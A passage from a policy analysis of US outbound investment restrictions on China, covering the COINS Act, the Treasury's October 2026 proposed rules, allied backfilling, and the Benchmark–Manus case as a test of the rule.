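The Act largely keeps the existing rule's types of deal and main exceptions. It also exempts small deals, below a limit set by the Treasury. Investors will be able to ask the Treasury confidentially whether a deal is covered and get a non-binding answer, though Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicts that the procedure will be narrow. The Treasury must also look for deals that investors should have reported but didn't. It may publish a partial list of covered companies, an idea it rejected in 2024.

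A separate part of the Act, *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), deals with named companies. The president may use IEEPA powers to stop Americans from buying significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt if the company has knowingly done significant business in defence or surveillance technology. This could cover the warship builder that the existing rule does not. But it restricts only investment, so the consultants who worried Feddo could still advise the company.

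Congress thus combined three of the four designs and left out case-by-case review.

### How the Act compares with the letter

Gertz does not appear to have published anything about the Act. He and Kilcrease discussed the Trump memorandum on *Derisky Business*, but there is no transcript. The 2024 letter, a joint statement with four others, is therefore the best available guide to what he wanted.

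| What the letter asked for | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Codify the order's powers | Yes, until December 2032 |
| Fill gaps left by IEEPA | Partly: a basis outside emergency law, and power to cover new types of transaction |
| Money and staff | Permission to spend up to $150 million a year for two years, and faster hiring |
| Intelligence support | No dedicated funding; the Treasury consults the Director of National Intelligence, where applicable, on technologies to add |
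| Outreach to allies | Encouraged, with yearly reports to Congress |
| Stronger entity-based restrictions | Yes, if the president chooses to use them |
| LPs to obtain a promise covering all of a fund's capital | No: the promise covers only the LP's own capital |
| Exempt partial buyouts that end Chinese majority ownership | No: the buyer must take the seller's whole interest |
| Report companies that move into covered work after the deal | No |
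| Limits on the government's use of reports | Partly: reports stay confidential, but officials may use them for national security |
| Public reporting on the programme | Partly: a yearly unclassified report to Congress |

The Act therefore includes most of what Gertz and his co-authors asked Congress for, but little of what they had asked the Treasury for. For limited partners and buyouts, Congress enacted much the same terms that the Treasury had chosen over their proposals.

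Codification only partly addresses Kilcrease's worry about durability. Under the Act, the Treasury "shall" require reports but "may" impose bans, so a future Treasury secretary who disliked the bans could remove them, and investors would then only have to report the deals. The secretary would first have to consult the public on new regulations, which takes longer than rescinding an order. The Act also expires seven years after it became law, though the president could still restrict investment under IEEPA after that, since Congress left those powers intact.

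Funding is also uncertain. Congress authorised $150 million for each of two fiscal years, but it has to provide the money in a separate law. In January 2026 Skadden reported that the Treasury was requesting less than $10 million and seven new staff for the programme. The programme had received few reports and may not need $150 million, but seven people will struggle to search for unreported deals in five sectors and six countries.

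### The Treasury's proposal of October 2026

The Treasury took ten months to propose regulations under the Act. Its October 2026 proposal would ban investment in companies that develop any AI system, and it adds biotechnology, which Congress had not listed. According to WilmerHale, the ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, and those that develop brain-computer interfaces. The Treasury proposed bans, mostly without technical limits, although Rhodium Group had expected it to begin by asking for reports on biotechnology to learn where the risks lay.

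Rhodium Group describes several other extensions:

- The chip bans would cover high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, and chips hardened against radiation.
- Americans who run foreign companies would have to report any reportable deal they knowingly direct. At present they must only stay out of banned ones.
- A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management, even without owning half of it.
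- A reportable deal would become a banned one if the target or an affiliate were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The last of these would widen the entity-based restriction, but stopping investment in the warship builder would still take separate action by the president.

The rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. The Treasury has therefore not taken up the memorandum's idea of restricting portfolio investment in general.

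Kilcrease had hoped that a statute would avoid the mission creep she saw under IEEPA. Yet the Treasury used its new power to add a whole sector the first time it wrote rules under the Act, and Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that the Act still leaves the executive wide latitude. However, the Treasury now has to consult Congress and the public before it adds a sector. It is accepting comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026.

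## Can the restrictions work without allies, and how would anyone know?

The Treasury's new rules will apply only to US persons, however broadly it writes them. If the Delaware firm has to drop its deal in Shenzhen, a fund in London or Tokyo can buy the same 10% stake in the start-up. In August 2024, Bauerle Danzman and colleagues warned of a "high risk" of this backfilling if the United States acted alone. They thought investors elsewhere could replace both American capital and its "associated benefits".

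The case for the rules rests more on the advice and contacts that investors provide than on their money. If the London fund supplies cash but can't find the start-up a chief engineer, the American ban has still deprived the start-up of help. If the fund is as well connected as the Delaware firm, the ban has only changed who earns the profit. Gertz and his co-authors give no evidence in their summary about which case is more common.

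American companies that build plants in China have a similar worry. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business groups supported the rules' narrow design but feared that foreign firms would take any market share American companies lost there.

### Why foreign officials were doubtful

Gertz and his co-authors reported that foreign officials they spoke to were highly sceptical that other countries needed such rules. The officials pointed out that their economies had no large venture capital industry to restrict.

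This objection also weakens the warning about backfilling, since a country with few venture funds can't easily replace American ones. But a fund can raise money in one country and invest it from another, and venture capital isn't the only way to pass on know-how. For example, a European chip equipment maker that opens a development centre in China will train engineers there.

Bauerle Danzman and colleagues therefore advised the US government not to present venture capital as the only reason for restrictions. They thought corporate investment might even be easier to monitor, because companies disclose more about their overseas investments than venture funds do. Allies might be more willing to act if their task looked simpler than the American one. Each could focus on the kinds of investment its own companies were most likely to make, without producing a "carbon copy" of the US rules. Taiwan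 has screened its companies' investments in mainland China since the 1990s, which shows that a programme can be built around manufacturers.

Rules tailored to each country leave different gaps. If a European government screened investment in factories but not investment by funds, a Chinese start-up that had lost its American investors could still raise money from that country's funds. Tailored rules work only if investors don't move into these gaps.

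### An exception for allies, and Europe's slow start

The authors also welcomed an exception for partners and allies, and offered principles for developing it. The Treasury kept the exception in the final rule. The Treasury secretary first designates a country, considering whether it addresses the risks of outbound investment, and then decides which types of transaction that country's measures deal with adequately.

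Suppose an American company wants to join a Japanese chipmaker in a venture with a Chinese packaging firm. If the secretary had designated Japan and accepted its controls on such ventures, the American company could go ahead. The rule did not designate any country. The exception also gives governments only a modest incentive to adopt such controls, because it helps them only if their companies want American partners in deals that the US rules would otherwise cover.

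So far, the European Commission has asked EU members, in a 2025 recommendation, to review investments made since January 2021 in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, the same three fields the US rule covers. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains that members had to send a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026, after which the Commission would consider whether to act. The law firm found no details of a possible EU screening mechanism. It says progress was gradual because investment policy remains mainly a matter for the member states.

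The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, saw a gap in Europe's defences but hoped the monitoring would show how big a problem it was, "if a problem at all". Feddo similarly wanted the United States to establish that there was a gap before legislating. The European reviews could also test the warning about backfilling, because they cover four years before the US rule took effect. A rise in European investment in Chinese chip and AI companies after January 2025, especially in the kinds of deals Americans had to give up, would support that warning.

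The COINS Act directs the US government to encourage similar programmes abroad, but in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking how the rules would affect American competitiveness against "major economies that lack such regimes".

### Trade agreements as an inducement

An ally that restricts its investors gives up business in China and may face Chinese retaliation. Gertz and Kilcrease looked to trade policy for something to offer allies in return. In a February 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by CNAS (2025), they proposed rebuilding US trade policy around economic security, in cooperation with close allies.

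CNAS's *Launch Economic Security Agreements* (2025) describes how such deals could work. The partners would open their markets to each other in critical sectors, to offset what their companies lost in China. They would also align defensive policies such as export controls and investment screening. It suggests Britain, Australia and Japan as the first partners. An agreement with the EU would take longer, because powers are divided between the Commission and 27 member states.

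This is a better incentive than the exception in the Treasury's rule, because it offers a benefit to an ally's exporters even if they never invest alongside Americans. But "investment screening" usually means checking investments coming into a country, and the proposal doesn't mention outbound restrictions.

*Economic Security in North America* (Kilcrease and Gertz 2025), which offers advice for the 2026 review of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), mentions outbound investment controls briefly. One of its five main recommendations on investment is that the three governments share information and give early warnings about foreign investment screening and "the potential for outbound investment controls". Early warnings could help against backfilling by Canadian investors if, for example, Washington told Ottawa that a Chinese company had just lost its American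 backer. But the investment recommendations are mainly about inbound screening, above all getting Mexico to set up a screening programme.

In *The Case for Bringing Economic Security Priorities into U.S. Trade Agreements*, a post on a trade law blog, Gertz (2025) explained the approach and compared it with recent US deals with Malaysia and Cambodia, which commit those countries to adopting measures equivalent to American restrictions. He worried that such commitments would be "extremely difficult to implement in practice". If Washington asked Malaysia for a particular export control, Malaysia might reply that it had no law allowing one, or no officials able to run it.

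Gertz and Kilcrease would have partners first commit to having the necessary laws, and then discuss specific measures. Each government would still make its own decisions on national security. The same order would make sense for outbound investment, though Gertz doesn't apply it there. A country that has never restricted its own investors would need a legal power to do so, and an office to use it, before it could match an American ban. But a partner could pass the law and never use it. In CNAS's extract from a later article, *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation*, Gertz similarly writes that a binding commitment in a trade deal "provides no guarantee of on-the-ground policy alignment".

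The blogger Gertz was answering raised more basic doubts in *Economic Security in Trade Agreements* (2025). He asked what economic security meant, whom it was supposed to protect against, and whether trade agreements already dealt with it sufficiently. Kilcrease and Gertz define it as protection against national security risks that arise from "otherwise ordinary commercial interactions". This definition fits venture capital investment well, but it is broad enough to cover much other trade too.

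Uncertainty about American policy is another obstacle. Kilcrease and Gertz found Canada and Mexico willing to align with Washington on China, but afraid of facing Chinese retaliation alone if Washington then softened its position. The administration had sent mixed signals about technology restrictions, and its tariffs had made both countries doubt that it would keep its trade commitments. Kilcrease and Gertz suggest tariff relief to rebuild confidence and a joint committee to plan for retaliation. These would help, but neither could assure Canada that a future president would keep the US restrictions.

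### What Gertz wanted the government to measure

Even with allies' support, the government would need to know whether the restrictions were achieving anything. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues asked the Treasury to commit to public reports on how it ran the programme, and suggested specific information to include. On 20 January 2025, 18 days after the rule took effect, Gertz and Kilcrease made a broader request in CNAS's *Publish an Economic Security Strategy*. They wanted the new administration to state its goals, list the tools it had for each one, strengthen enforcement, and evaluate the results.

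They used chips to explain why the tools should be considered together. Subsidies under the CHIPS Act, export controls and outbound restrictions all help the United States keep "as large a lead as possible" over China in advanced semiconductors. If China fell further behind, officials who looked at only one of these policies might credit it with an effect that another had caused. The strategy would also clarify which agency was responsible for what.

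Gertz and Kilcrease pointed out that banned chips were still reaching China and Russia, and that officials had long complained about outdated computer systems. They wanted the government to have better data and analytical tools, including AI, to detect evasion. They also wanted it to release as much evaluation data as possible so that outside researchers could check its conclusions.

They don't say how to evaluate the restrictions, and their example of a goal, "as large a lead as possible", is hard to test because it sets no point at which the restrictions have done enough or cost too much. A goal such as delaying a particular military capability by two years would be easier to test, though the government might not want to publish it.

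The Treasury's published count of notifications is little help in assessing the bans, because an investor who abandons a banned deal has nothing to report. The count also depends on investors classifying their own deals correctly, which was the issue in the programme's best-known case.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

In the spring of 2025, Benchmark Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up whose AI agent does tasks such as researching topics and building apps. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on 9 May that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new rules covered the deal and, if not, why not. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither Benchmark nor the Treasury would comment.

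The inquiry came after other technology investors publicly criticised the deal. Phil Ludvigson, a former Treasury official, told Foreign Investment Watch that he had expected this kind of enforcement because Treasury officials had signalled it at a conference six months earlier.

According to Semafor, several law firms had advised Benchmark that it didn't need to report the investment because Manus was not technically Chinese. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries including China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China. But a headquarters in China is enough for a company to count as Chinese under the rule, and Manus announced only in July 2025 that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, as Gordon reports in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026). On those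 facts, incorporation in the Cayman Islands would not have been enough to exempt Manus.

The lawyers' stronger argument was that Manus was a "wrapper", meaning that it built products on top of other companies' AI models. It used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned only some of them. Substantive changes to someone else's model count as development, so whether Manus was a developer could depend on how much it had altered the models it used and whose computing counted.

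Suppose Manus fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, and the original developer had trained that model on 15 trillion. These figures are invented, but the formula used earlier for DeepSeek shows how much the choice matters:

- Fine-tuning alone: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 operations
- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

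The first figure is less than 0.5% of the reporting threshold, and the second is 63 times the threshold. If the original training counted, Benchmark should have reported the deal but could still have made it.

Semafor also noted that recent gains in AI had come less from training and more from running models repeatedly until they reached a good answer. A company could advance the field this way without training a large model, so a threshold based on training compute would not cover it.

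The Treasury has not announced a result, so the case doesn't settle how the rule treats wrappers, but it does show why Gertz and his co-authors wanted public reporting. Other investors would know whether to report similar deals if the Treasury published even a short anonymised summary of its reasoning.

### What happened to Manus afterwards

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion and said the start-up would close its Chinese operations. Gordon reports that in April 2026 China's economic planning agency blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. In Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026), the reporter who first reported the Treasury inquiry wrote that he had expected American scrutiny to be the biggest problem, but "it was China".

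By October, Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital, also took part.

The new round was more than six times the size of the one Benchmark had led, so Manus could raise money without an American lead investor. The round's backers included some of China's best-known technology investors. Cooperation with allies such as Britain and Japan can limit how much their investors replace American money, but it can't stop Chinese investors from doing so.

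Manus is only one company, and by October 2026 it was famous. Benchmark invested much earlier, and the firm's name and contacts may have helped Manus attract Meta. American involvement may also have drawn Manus away from China. Gordon suggests that it could have moved to Singapore because of US scrutiny, or to get advanced American chips. If so, the American rules had encouraged a promising AI company to leave China, until Beijing intervened.

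### Separating a fall in investment from the effect of the rule

American investment in China had already fallen substantially by 2024, as Bauerle Danzman told Congress, so the rule cannot explain the whole decline. Comparing investment before and after the rule would overstate its effect. An evaluation would have to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

One way to estimate the rule's effect is to compare Chinese AI start-ups with companies that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose American investment in the start-ups falls from $1 billion a year to $400 million, while American investment in Chinese consumer brands falls by 40 per cent. If AI investment would also have fallen by 40 per cent without the rule, to $600 million, the rule accounts for the remaining $200 million of the decline. If investors from other countries then supply $150 million more than they otherwise would have,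 the start-ups are only $50 million worse off. This calculation leaves out any loss of advice and contacts.

The comparison could easily mislead. After DeepSeek's success, investors might have put more money into Chinese AI even as they lost interest in consumer brands. The rule would then have done more than the calculation suggests. American funds might also have stopped investing in China altogether to avoid legal trouble, which would reduce investment in both groups. Some firms acted before the rule existed, including Sequoia, which separated from its Chinese business after years of criticism that, according to Semafor, helped bring about the restrictions. A study starting in 2024 would miss these early departures.

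China has since introduced its own restrictions. Citing Bloomberg, Quartz (2026) reports that around the time of the Manus decision in April, Chinese agencies told the AI companies Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had advance clearance. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, faced similar limits.

These instructions single out both AI and Americans. From the spring of 2026, comparing Chinese AI companies with other Chinese companies, or American investors with European ones, would therefore mix the effects of the two governments' policies. The best period for judging the US rule is the 15 months or so before that. The first report to Congress under the COINS Act is due by June 2027, and the Congressional Research Service says it must include enforcement actions. To help judge the rule, the report would need to give separate figures for those months.
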